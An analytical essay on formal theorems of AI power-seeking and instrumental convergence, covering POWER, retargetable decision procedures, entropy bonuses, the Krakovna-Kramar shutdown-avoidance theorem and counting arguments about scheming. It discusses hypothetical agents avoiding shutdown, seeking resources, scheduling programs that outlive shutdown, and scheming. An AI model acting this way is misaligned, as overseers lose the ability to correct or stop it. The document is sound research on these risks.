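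Shimi thought this only moved the subjective choice to an earlier stage, since somebody has to choose the encoding. A very crude version of Pac-Man might have three states: the start, death by ghost, and permanent survival. Dying and surviving are then one lasting outcome each, so avoiding the ghost doesn't keep more options open. Shimi expected practical needs to rule out the extremes, because an encoding with too few states makes the agent incompetent and one with too many is unwieldy. He thought that mostly the same actions would count as power-seeking under the reasonable encodings in between.

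Turner's point was that once we know how people will build an agent and how its environment works, nothing subjective remains. He did not claim that only one architecture is correct. His point seems right, and it answers the objection that the theorems can prove anything. It also means that choosing a different interface may really change which actions seek power, because the interface determines the states and reward functions the agent can have.

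### The chatbot and the action logger

Ofer's main example was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. Suppose the chatbot can keep adding messages even after the customer closes the browser. Two different sequences of messages never lead to the same state, and the number of possible next messages is always the same, so the states form a tree with constant branching. All branches have the same structure, so every state has the same POWER if rewards are independent and identically distributed.

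Turner agreed but didn't see this as a problem. Nothing in such a conversation can stop the chatbot from writing another message, so most goals over the text don't favour any particular kind of message. Ofer objected that a very capable chatbot might write something that lets it take over the customer's computer, gain resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this describes a different environment. If the model allows for people switching the chatbot off, or for the chatbot gaining resources that give it more options, its POWER will change accordingly.

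Ofer then argued that one can turn any environment into a tree by adding a device that records every action the agent chooses but doesn't affect anything else. In an office with an off switch, for example, no two action sequences would then lead to the same state, because the records would differ. POWER would become equal everywhere, and the tendency to avoid shutdown would disappear. Ofer found it hard to believe that adding a harmless record could make instrumental convergence disappear when the rest of the world stayed the same. Salge and colleagues had described the same effect on empowerment in 2013, using their agent that senses all its past actions.

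In Turner's view, both descriptions of the office are correct, but they involve different sets of goals. If the goals range over every combination of office and record, a goal can reward any sequence of actions by referring to the record. Most such goals give the agent no particular reason to stay on. The original goals, carried over to the new model, ignore the record, so just as many of them favour staying on as before. Turner thought that the goals people want to give an agent are much more structured than random preferences over action records.

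Ofer agreed that the choice of goals was crucial, and suggested giving more weight to goals with short descriptions. Goals that depend on many past actions in an arbitrary way need very long descriptions, so they would get little weight. Turner accepted that one could calculate POWER with such a weighting, but he wasn't sure it would have the effect Ofer wanted, since many simple goals also refer to the record of past actions.

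They also disagreed about whether the recording device was special. Ofer said a security camera in the room would work just as well. Turner answered that a camera can't record the choices of a robot that has been destroyed, whereas Ofer's device, by assumption, still can. This difference matters for the effect of finer actions because a device that keeps recording after shutdown splits shutdown into distinct outcomes as finely as it splits everything else, while one that stops at shutdown splits only the outcomes of staying on.

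### What finer actions do to a tree

Suppose an agent makes ten choices and its goal assigns an independent random reward to each complete history. With two actions per step, there are 1,024 histories, and 512 begin with each action. With four, there are 1,048,576, and 262,144 begin with each action. The finer actions add many more histories, but each first action still begins the best history for an equal share of goals, which is half with two actions and a quarter with four.

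The result is very different if one of the options at the first step ends the agent's influence. With two actions, one shuts the agent down and the other leaves it nine more choices to make, so the agent stays on in 2⁹ = 512 histories and shuts down in one. With four actions, three keep the agent on, so it stays on in 3 × 4⁹ = 786,432 histories and still shuts down in one. The share of goals that favour staying on rises from 99.8% to about 99.9999%.

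Splitting the shutdown action as well would not undo this. If each of the original two actions comes in two versions, and the record shows which version the agent chose, there are two shutdown histories and 524,288 others. The ratio is still 262,144 to 1, because the finer division splits the shutdown branch only once but splits the surviving branch at each of the ten steps.

These huge ratios depend on the assumption that shutdown is possible only at the first step. If one of the four actions is instead an off switch at every step, the agent is still on at the end of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories and has shut down at some point in 29,524, a ratio of only 2 to 1. With eleven actions, one of them an off switch, the ratio is 9 to 1. Adding actions still favours staying on, but the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, much more slowly than the number of sequences. Few goals favour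 immediate shutdown, which with four actions is only one of the 88,573 histories, and most goals that favour shutdown favour it later.

The other assumption is that the goal depends on the whole history. Suppose the grid robot can switch itself off at the first step, and its goal depends only on where it finishes. Increasing the number of available moves from four to eight then raises the number of outcomes for staying on from 121 to 441, and the share of goals that favour staying on from 99.2% to 99.8%. If the goal depended on the exact sequence of moves, goals that favour staying on would outnumber those that favour switching off by about a million to one with four moves and about a billion to one with eight.

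### Tokens, tool calls and shell access

A language model's input normally includes the text it has written so far, so at the level of tokens it has something close to Ofer's recording device. A model that chooses from 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of twenty tokens. If the model is writing commands for a computer, most of these sequences are meaningless and produce only an error message. Many of the rest have identical effects, such as commands that differ only in whether they call a temporary file "notes" or "draft".

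A designer could make the model write one letter at a time instead of one token at a time. Each command would take more steps, but as long as the model has room to finish, it could write the same commands as before, so the change would create no new effects on the computer. It would matter only for goals that concern the text itself, or if it affected which commands the model tends to write.

The effect of adding a tool depends on whether the agent could already do the same thing without it. The seven ready-made tools in Fan and colleagues' experiment mostly duplicated what bash could do, so they added many action sequences but few outcomes. A payment tool adds new outcomes if the agent previously had no way to spend money. In the example with four outcomes for staying on and one for shutdown, suppose the payment tool adds four lasting outcomes that only a running agent can bring about. The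 share of goals that favour staying on then rises from 80% to 8/9, or about 89%. Adding a hundred alternative names for the payment tool would not change this share.

A shell, such as bash, usually gives an agent far more options than a single-purpose tool does. The agent can change files, start programs and contact other machines, and the effects may last after the conversation ends. Many of these actions are easy to reverse. An agent that creates a folder can delete it again, so for a patient agent, the states with and without the folder have nearly the same POWER. Deleting the only copy of a password can change POWER much more if it permanently locks the agent, or its operators, out of a system. One irreversible command may therefore matter more for power-seeking than many reversible ones.

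Shell access can also change the effects of shutdown, because an agent may be able to schedule a program that keeps running after somebody switches the agent off. Shutdown can then lead to many outcomes, depending on what the agent chose in advance for the program to do. The agent can now achieve some goals after shutdown that used to require staying on, so its incentive to resist shutdown may be weaker for those goals. But it has more POWER than before while it is running, and switching it off no longer ends its influence. Counting every shutdown as the same outcome would miss these effects.

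## Does the number of ways matter to an agent that explores or samples?

Adding a button that does the same thing as an existing one doesn't change how an optimal robot behaves, but it does affect a robot that presses buttons at random. Suppose the robot in the corridor picks one of its three actions with equal probability, so that it enters a room two times in three. If the designer adds nine more "wait" buttons, no new outcomes become possible, but ten of the twelve buttons now keep the robot in the corridor, so it enters a room only one time in six.

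Training depends on this kind of randomness, because an agent gets rewards only for actions it has tried. A language model also samples each token from a probability distribution.

### Retargetable decision procedures

Turner and Tadepalli asked how much of the argument about most goals survives when the agent is not optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a goal input θ, such as a reward function, and brings about outcomes with certain probabilities. An input favours a set of outcomes B over another set A if the procedure is more likely to end in B than in A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B n times over if, for every orbit of inputs, there are n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

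1. Each rearrangement turns every input that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The result is always an input that the procedure accepts.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same input, even when they start from different ones.

If k inputs in an orbit favour A, the rearrangements therefore give at least nk different inputs that favour B. The scaling law's guarantee of n/(n + 1) follows as before, but without assuming that the agent picks the best outcome.

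Many imperfect procedures pass the test. Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the outcome's worth and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. At T = 1, it avoids the ghost with at least 99.3% probability in four of the six arrangements. An agent that picks the worst outcome also avoids the ghost in four of the six. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always avoids the ghost when it is worth 0 and half the time otherwise, so it never favours the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

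Their counterexample is a decision-maker that picks the ghost whatever its goal input is. No rearrangement changes its choice, so adding a thousand kinds of fruit would make no difference. The same is true of a robot that repeats a fixed routine. We can't infer anything about such a robot from the number of outcomes until we know that its behaviour responds to its goal.

All these procedures choose among outcomes, which is very different from choosing among actions. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Most of Pac-Man's possible final screens lie beyond the first level, so a player who picks one at random and can reach it will usually survive the early ghosts, while a player who presses random keys soon dies.

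### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If it takes the first action with the highest immediate reward, swapping the reward for "down" with that of each other action gives four rearrangements. At least four fifths of the reward functions with a strict preference therefore favour an action other than "down". The same bound holds for an agent that learns these rewards by trial and error, mostly repeating the best action so far and occasionally trying a random one.

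Now suppose that every first action except "down" kills the agent. If the reward depends only on the first action, most reward functions still make one of the other four actions optimal. If the reward depends on what is on the screen much later, most reward functions make "down" optimal, because the agent has to be alive to reach most screens. Adding more fatal actions would strengthen the tendency to die in the first case and have no effect in the second.

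In the longer version of the example, the question is whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, since the agent can find more items, score more points and see more places. The scaling law therefore implies that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises the reward of the final screen leaves the room.

A real training algorithm can't search every sequence of 1,000 moves, so the result also depends on how well it explores. Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward that assigns a fixed value to each kind of item the agent holds at the end. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room, whatever the items are worth. An algorithm that could explore the next three rooms would be retargetable. Its agent would stay in the first room only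 if the key there were worth more than the sword further on, and swapping those two values would make it leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, which solved the game in 2021, can probably find far more combinations of items.

From this they conjecture that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, and so produce power-seeking policies for more reward functions. One advantage of the example is that it rearranges the values of four items, which a designer might plausibly do, instead of the rewards of individual screens. But the argument about item values is only semi-formal, and a single swap guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favours leaving. The argument also relies on the assumption, which they present as speculation, that changing the reward changes what the trained agent pursues.

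### What an entropy bonus rewards

Some training algorithms reward randomness directly. The entropy of a policy at a state is −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a and the logarithm is natural. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log k if it chooses evenly among k actions. Maximum-entropy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), add α times this entropy to the reward at every step, which discourages the agent from settling on one action too early. If Q(a) is the total that follows from action a, including later bonuses, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). The value of the state is then

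V = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

Suppose a designer replaces every action in some region with m identical copies, and the agent never leaves that region. Let D be the resulting increase in the value of each state. The sum now has m times as many terms, and each Q rises by γD because the next state is also worth D more:

V + D = α log [m Σ exp((Q(a) + γD)/α)] = V + α log m + γD

Therefore D = α log m/(1 − γ). With α = 0.1, m = 10 and γ = 0.99, the copies add 0.23 per step and about 23 in total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most any region can yield in reward is 100, so the copies add almost a quarter of the maximum. The agent would choose the region with the copies unless an otherwise identical region gave at least 0.23 more reward per step.

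In some models, this amounts to a preference for power. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) studies agents whose only reward is entropy. These agents avoid death states, where only one action is available forever, because those states offer no further entropy. For the office robot with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, choosing evenly among three actions at every step is worth about 11 in bonuses, which the robot loses if switching it off ends the training episode. In the original model, however, the robot still has three actions when off, all of which do nothing. If the algorithm counts them, being off earns the full bonus.

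An entropy bonus can even favour states where the agent has no control. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the range earns a reward of 1 and the rest earns −20, while in the bad state every action earns −1. With α = 1, the soft value, computed with an integral in place of the sum, is about −0.6 in the good state and −0.3 in the bad one. SAC learned to enter the bad state, where it could act randomly without losing reward. PPO, a common algorithm run here without the maximum-entropy objective, learned to enter the good one. More training would not have corrected SAC's choice, because the bad state is better under the objective with the bonus.

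### Outcomes with many routes

Maximum-entropy agents also favour outcomes that they can reach by many routes. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, consider tasks with a fixed end where the total reward depends only on the outcome. With no discounting and no chance events, the best policy under the entropy bonus reaches outcome x with probability proportional to

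n(x) exp(R(x)/α)

R(x) is the reward for outcome x, and n(x) is the number of trajectories that lead to it. In one example, an agent builds small molecules out of fragments and can assemble one of them in two orders, so it produces that molecule twice as often as the molecule's reward warrants.

If the starting cell and the northernmost cell of the four-move grid carry the same reward, a maximum-entropy robot is 63,504 times as likely to end its ten steps at the start, because 63,504 sequences of moves end there and only one ends at the northernmost cell. The two cells would be equally likely if the northernmost one had an extra reward of α log 63,504, or about 1.1 for α = 0.1.

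Deleu and colleagues remove the bias by adjusting the reward so that all the routes to an outcome share its weight. Each of the two orders of assembly then counts for half, and the molecule's probability depends only on its reward. Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, found a similar problem in generative flow networks, which learn to build objects with probability proportional to reward. Attaching an atom at either of two symmetrical places gives the same molecule, and a model that treats these as different results learns the wrong probabilities. It produces too few symmetrical molecules when it builds atom by atom, and favours symmetrical fragments when it builds from ready-made fragments. To correct this, they scale the reward by the number of symmetries of the finished object.

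### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models commonly use a different term in training. They penalise the model for departing from a reference policy π₀, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The value of a state becomes

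V = α log Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α)

Suppose again that every action has m identical copies, which share the original action's probability equally. Each copy then has probability π₀(a)/m, and the m terms add up to the original one, so the value doesn't change and the 23 points from the earlier example disappear. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reached the same conclusion for agents without external rewards. Under a relative entropy objective, their agents don't prefer states with more actions, even if the reference policy chooses evenly among the available actions.

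Copies do matter if they take probability from other actions. If the corridor robot's reference policy chooses each button with equal probability, adding nine "wait" buttons raises the reference probability of waiting from 1/3 to 10/12. A robot that expects the same reward from every button will then wait five-sixths of the time. For a language model, fifty ways to phrase a command make the command more likely only if the reference model gives the fifty phrasings more total probability than it would have given a single phrasing.

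Some language-model training also includes an entropy bonus. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) explains that maximising entropy pulls the model towards choosing evenly among all its tokens, nearly all of which are wrong at any given point. It proposes computing the entropy over a smaller set of tokens that depends on the input. According to a survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), models have performed well both with and without explicit entropy bonuses. We can therefore infer little about language models from the effect of copies on SAC unless we know which terms their training used.

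### Experiments with redundant actions

In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) tested how duplicate actions affect learning. Their agent started in the bottom right corner of a four-room building and had 100 steps to reach a goal in the top left corner. It could move up, down, left or right, but the action set contained n copies of "right". With 35 copies, an agent that picks uniformly at random from the action set moves right 92% of the time. As n increased, the agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) stopped reaching the goal and wandered near the start.

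Their remedy is to reward the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action. In an environment without chance events, the bonus for an action becomes −log of the combined probability of all actions with the same effect, so the 35 copies count as one. To find the copies without being given a list, the algorithm trains a network to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it, and treats actions as equivalent if the network's predictions don't distinguish them. With this change, the agent reached the goal.

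Baram and colleagues also tested the remedy on simulated robots, which had continuous actions and no added copies. It helped considerably when the robot received no reward until it had travelled a certain distance, but made little difference when the robot received a reward at every step. Redundant actions thus seem to do most harm when the agent has to find its first reward by chance.

Later work still treats redundancy as a practical problem. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each action affects the next state and suppresses redundant actions during exploration. But the number of equivalent actions can still matter after they are grouped. In *WebOperator* (2025), a web agent merges equivalent candidate actions and can add up their scores. Two equivalent actions with scores of 0.4 each become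 one with 0.8, which outranks a different action with 0.5. An action can therefore be chosen because the agent proposed it more than once.

### Finding a route by chance

Suppose the grid robot must make ten particular moves in the right order to reach a master key. If it chooses each move at random, with equal probability, from four options, each attempt succeeds with probability 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million, and a million attempts give it a 61% chance of finding the key at least once. If the designer then divides each move into ten finer ones, such as ten speeds, and only one speed works at each step, the probability falls to 40⁻¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁶, and the robot will almost certainly not find the key in a million attempts.

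If all ten speeds work, the probability is (10/40)¹⁰, which is 4⁻¹⁰ again. If two of the ten work, it is about one in 10¹³. The probability depends on the share of available actions that work at each step. Finer actions can therefore make a robot that explores at random less likely to find a route to power, even though they increase the number of routes.

Frequent rewards make the search much easier. If the robot receives a reward after each correct move and remembers it, it needs about 40 tries per move with forty actions and 4 with four, or roughly 400 and 40 tries over ten moves. Longer actions can also help, because they reduce the number of decisions. But adding ready-made sequences to the action set gives the agent more choices at each step, which can make exploration much harder. *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions* (2025) proposes applying what the agent learns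 about one action to similar actions, so that it first finds the right group and then the best action within it.

Random exploration can also preserve power, even when the agent has no goal. Suppose one of the robot's four actions is an off switch. If the robot chooses uniformly at random, it has a 6% chance of still being on after ten steps. With 39 harmless actions and one off switch, the chance is 78%. Extra actions therefore help a random agent keep power that only one specific action would lose, but make it less likely to gain power that requires a precise sequence of actions.

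A commenter in an online discussion ran an informal experiment on agents partway through learning. They generated artificial environments in which a few states had many exits and most had few. They then ran policy iteration, a method that repeatedly calculates the value of the current policy and improves it. They measured power-seeking by the correlation between a state's value and its number of exits. Before the method converged, this correlation often rose above its level under the final, optimal policy.

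The result is weak evidence that a half-trained agent could seek more power than its goal calls for. The posted plot showed five runs, and the number of exits is only a rough substitute for POWER. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when an agent has to find its routes by chance, because policy iteration works from a complete model of the environment. The commenter thought the effect might vanish if states with many exits were hard to reach, and wondered how it would depend on the size of the environment and the number of rewarding states.

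### Routes supplied by pretraining

A language model has already learned from text which actions are likely, so its first attempts aren't random. If it gives each correct token of a twenty-token command a probability of 0.8, it will write the whole command about once in 87 attempts. Manuals and forum posts explain, for example, how to schedule a program that keeps running after its user logs out. A model trained on such text can try this on an early attempt, while an agent typing random tokens would almost never find it.

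To estimate how hard a route is for a pretrained model to find, it is therefore more useful to add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that would work. The size of the action space is a very poor guide. Fifty phrasings with a probability of 0.02% each add up to 1%, so the number of ways can matter even if each phrasing is rare. But if the model would almost never write any of the fifty, their combined probability is still close to zero.

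Reinforcement learning may then narrow the range of routes the model tries. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on reasoning tasks frequently makes a model's choices nearly deterministic. It attributes part of this to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Because pretrained models concentrate most of their probability on a few tokens, clipping the updates that reinforce good answers lowers entropy (the randomness of the model's choices), while clipping those that discourage bad answers raises it. Developers can adjust the two limits to keep the model exploring. A model that has narrowed to one route will rarely try the others, so training will provide little information about what it would do with them.

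## Do these counts predict what a trained agent will do?

The theorems about most goals give a goal and each of its rearrangements equal weight, but training makes some goals far more likely than others. Developers who reward a robot for sorting letters probably won't end up with one whose goal is to shred them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. They assume the agent learns a goal, which may differ from the reward its developers used, and represent that goal as a reward for each state.

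### Training-compatible goals

A goal is training-compatible if the trained agent's action is the best one for that goal in every state the agent visited during training. Krakovna and Kramar's example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, and the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though the feedback in training was correct.

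Many goals besides these two fit the definition. No training level had the coin in the middle, so a goal can assign any rewards in such a level without changing which behavior was best in training. A goal that rewards standing still whenever the coin is in the middle is therefore also training-compatible.

### The shutdown theorem

Suppose the trained agent reaches a new state where one action is certain to shut it down. It has never visited the shutdown state or any of the states it could reach by staying on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. If it stays on, it may be able to collect a state's reward many times. They call a state recurrent if some policy is certain to bring the agent back to it.

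For a policy that reaches a recurrent state x and keeps returning to it, the discounted number of visits is

V = Pr(in x after one step) + γ Pr(in x after two steps) + γ² Pr(in x after three steps) + …

V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but the proof only requires V to be greater than 1. Suppose V is 5, and shutdown is the best choice under a goal that assigns 10 to shutdown and 1 to x. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and returning to x repeatedly is worth at least 50, so shutdown is no longer the best choice. In general, shutdown can only be strictly best if its reward is higher than x's, so the swap always moves the higher reward to the state that the agent can revisit. Neither state occurred in training, so the new goal is also training-compatible.

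If n reachable states have V greater than 1, then by the same argument n different goals avoid shutdown for each goal that favours it. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals with a strict preference therefore avoid shutdown, as in the scaling law. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

More states qualify when the agent is more patient. Suppose a robot first reaches a room after five steps and can return to it every twenty steps. V is about 0.75 at γ = 0.9, so the room doesn't count, but about 5.3 at γ = 0.99, so it does.

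Since n counts states, adding actions doesn't always change it. A robot in the middle of an empty floor of 10 × 10 cells can revisit all 100 often enough at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is 99% whether it has four moves or eight. At γ = 0.5, only the neighbouring cells count, so adding diagonal moves raises n from four to eight and the guarantee from 80% to 89%.

A single extra action can also raise the guarantee a lot. If one-way doors lead through ten rooms and the robot can stay only in the last, that room is the only recurrent state and the guarantee is 50%. Adding an action that opens the doors from the other side makes all ten rooms recurrent and, for a patient robot, raises the guarantee to 91%.

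### What the theorem assumes about rewards and training

The swap can fail if rewards are negative. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −1, and the best way of staying on is to visit a state worth −0.5 ten times, for a total of −5. After the swap, shutdown is worth −0.5 and staying on totals −10, so shutdown is still better. Developers could create such a case by giving a robot a small penalty for every step to make it hurry.

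It also matters that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. In the earlier office examples, a robot that was off received the "off" reward at every step. Under that convention, the swap may not work for a room the robot can visit only occasionally.

The theorem assumes that shutdown never occurred in training, and developers can change whether this holds. If the caretaker switches the robot off on some training evenings and the robot learns to wait for this, a goal compatible with that behaviour can give "off" only certain rewards. Moving the reward for "off" elsewhere might make waiting a mistake, and the new goal would then no longer be compatible. The theorem could still apply to a kind of shutdown that the robot never met in training.

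Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't reach any training state from the new one. They acknowledge that this is a significant shift from training, but the assumption can be easy to satisfy, depending on how we define states. In CoinRun, the coin's position is part of the state, so a level with a moved coin shares no states with the training levels. Similarly, if the office gets a new carpet and the robot's camera can see it, every state is new. The theorem then treats the rewards in all these states as undetermined, although a robot that sorted letters before the change would probably keep sorting them.

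The proof seems to need the reverse condition too, which Krakovna and Kramar don't list. Suppose the robot could have walked from the mailroom into a new wing during training. A goal with a very high reward in that wing would have made leaving the mailroom the best action. Because the robot stayed, that goal isn't compatible with its behaviour, so some of the swaps would no longer be available.

### What if some compatible goals are more likely?

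The least plausible assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar present it as a simplification and ask for research into whether it holds. Without it, the result becomes

odds of avoiding shutdown ≥ n × w

where w is the average probability that training produces a given goal that avoids shutdown, divided by the average probability for a goal that favours it. A uniform choice means w = 1. With n = 9, the agent then avoids shutdown with at least 90% probability. If w is 1/9, the bound falls to 50%, and if w is 1/1,000, it falls to about 0.9%.

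If a richer action space raised n from 9 to 999 and w stayed the same, that last figure would rise back to about 50%. But w could easily change, because developers would also train the agent to use the new actions. We therefore can't tell whether shutdown avoidance becomes more likely just from the number of outcomes the actions add.

CoinRun is evidence that the goals compatible with training aren't all equally likely. If they had been, the agent could have done almost anything once the coin moved, but it ran to the end of the level as before. Training evidently favoured goals or habits that extended the agent's earlier behaviour in a simple way. The agent still didn't pursue the intended goal, so it isn't necessarily reassuring that some goals are more likely than others.

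### The comparison with overfitting

The theorem and the uniform choice together form what people in AI safety call a counting argument. The online essay *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against the use of this reasoning in Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. The report's counting argument is that schemers could have many different goals, whereas a non-schemer's motives must be benign, so there seem to be more possible schemers.

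Belrose and Pope compare this with overfitting, where a model learns its training examples but fails on new ones. Far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both. With ten possible labels, a function picked uniformly at random from all those that label the training images correctly would be expected to get 10% of new images right. Neural networks usually do much better, so counting the bad functions is little help in predicting which function training will find.

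The comparison with overfitting applies to large action spaces. If a language model can type any command, a huge number of policies match its training behaviour but do something bizarre in a new situation. That number alone doesn't make bizarre behaviour likely. However, a network that does well on new images of a familiar kind may still fail when the situation changes more, as the CoinRun agent did. The comparison gives us good reason to reject the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal, but it doesn't show that training will find the right one.

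Some readers defended a weaker form of the counting argument. One agreed that a strict version, with every goal equally likely, is very weak, but considered a looser version stronger, though still weak evidence. In the looser version, many kinds of goals could lead to scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously until we know more. Another reader replied that networks avoid overfitting because people worked hard to find ways to prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. That reply is a fair objection to Belrose and Pope's title, but it also implies that whether training produces scheming depends on the technique used. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said experiments seemed to him the most promising source of evidence.

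### Most goals or most successful plans

Turner has also come to consider his optimal-policy results practically irrelevant to alignment. Years earlier, a colleague had told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. The colleague gave the example of a human whose neurons were arranged in the best possible way for reproduction. Such a person would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, so we can't learn from them how actual people behave. Turner disagreed at the time but later called that a serious error. He still thinks that his work with Tadepalli on retargetable procedures might apply to realistic agents.

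More recently, Turner has distinguished instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals, from the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. People often confuse the two. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, defended a version of the second claim in 2023. He argued that if you picked a random plan that succeeds at some superhumanly ambitious technological project, with plans weighted by length, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. In his view, the danger is in the task itself, whatever the agent is like.

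Turner objects that the world determines which plans would work but not which one an agent picks. Weighting plans by length is already an assumption about how the agent chooses. An agent that is averse to lying will pick different plans from one that hates people, even if both could carry out the same plans. Turner does accept the weaker claim that optimising hard for success may tend to produce dangerous plans, largely because there are so many dangerous plans.

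Suppose 1,000 plans would achieve some goal, of which 990 are dangerous and 10 are safe. An agent that picks one at random will choose a dangerous plan 99% of the time. Now suppose the agent first checks each plan, and the check lets through 1% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones. On average, about ten dangerous plans and nine safe ones remain, so a random choice among them is dangerous 52% of the time. If new actions multiply the number of dangerous plans by ten and add no safe ones, this rises to 92%. The number of dangerous plans therefore strongly affects what an agent does if it samples plans and checks them imperfectly, but has much less effect if the agent rarely thinks of the dangerous plans.

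New actions can also make safe plans more attractive. Turner describes the alignment tax as the probability of success that an agent gives up by restricting itself to safe plans. If an agent needs more computing time and has no money, breaking into another machine may be the only plan that works. A payment tool adds to the agent's power, but it also lowers the alignment tax by letting the agent rent the time instead.

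### Would an agent pursue power because it is useful?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Arguments for existential risk need the still stronger claim that many agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

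In an earlier paper, Thorstad points out that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about avoiding shutdown and doesn't show that agents will try to acquire power. An agent that was already trying to disempower people would be harder to stop if it avoided shutdown, but that doesn't explain why it would try to disempower them. A larger n also doesn't measure how much harm an agent would accept to stay on.

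Thorstad also asks what happens if designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Thorstad thinks that either agents would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or they would treat it like ordinary shutdown because its states are all much alike, in which case the number of states doesn't predict their behaviour.

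As in the dispute about Pac-Man's death screen, the number of states matters only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them. A robot that cares only about sorting letters has no reason to enter Dreamland, and a new tool whose effects have nothing to do with letters gives it no extra reason to stay on.

In another example, Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he could also commit blackmail or murder, and he values both even less, the share of rearrangements of his values that favour a crime rises from a half to three quarters, but he is no more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects something similar of a superintelligent AI, even if its moral learning and training data are far from perfect.

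Thorstad's argument is convincing for an agent whose training has already given it firm values. It is weaker for an agent that is still exploring, because extra harmful actions can change what it tries and learns. His evidence for moral understanding is also limited. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the problem when asked directly, but not how a model would act during a long task with many tools.

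### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are random, but still doubts that it would tend to seek power. He considers a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that every possible world has the same expected value for Sia, that high and low values are equally likely, and that the values of different worlds are independent. If Sia then faces a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be better, whatever the actions are. This holds even when the choice is whether to seek resources.

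Gallow does find three biases. One is that Sia tends to preserve its present desires, because if they changed, its later choices would satisfy them less well. Another is that it tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance. If values are normally distributed, the spread of an action's expected value is proportional to √(Σp²), where p is the probability of each possible resulting world. This is 1 for a certain result and about 0.32 for ten equally likely ones. When there are several alternatives, an action with a wider spread is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. Finer control could therefore make an action more likely to be chosen by making its result more certain, even if it adds no new outcomes.

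The third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later, much as most goals favoured waiting in the candy example. But Gallow shows that this isn't a bias towards survival. If Sia can play up to five rounds of Russian roulette and may stop before any round, it has six plans, five of which involve playing at least once. If each plan is equally likely, Sia plays the first round with probability 5/6, because playing offers more later choices even though it might be fatal.

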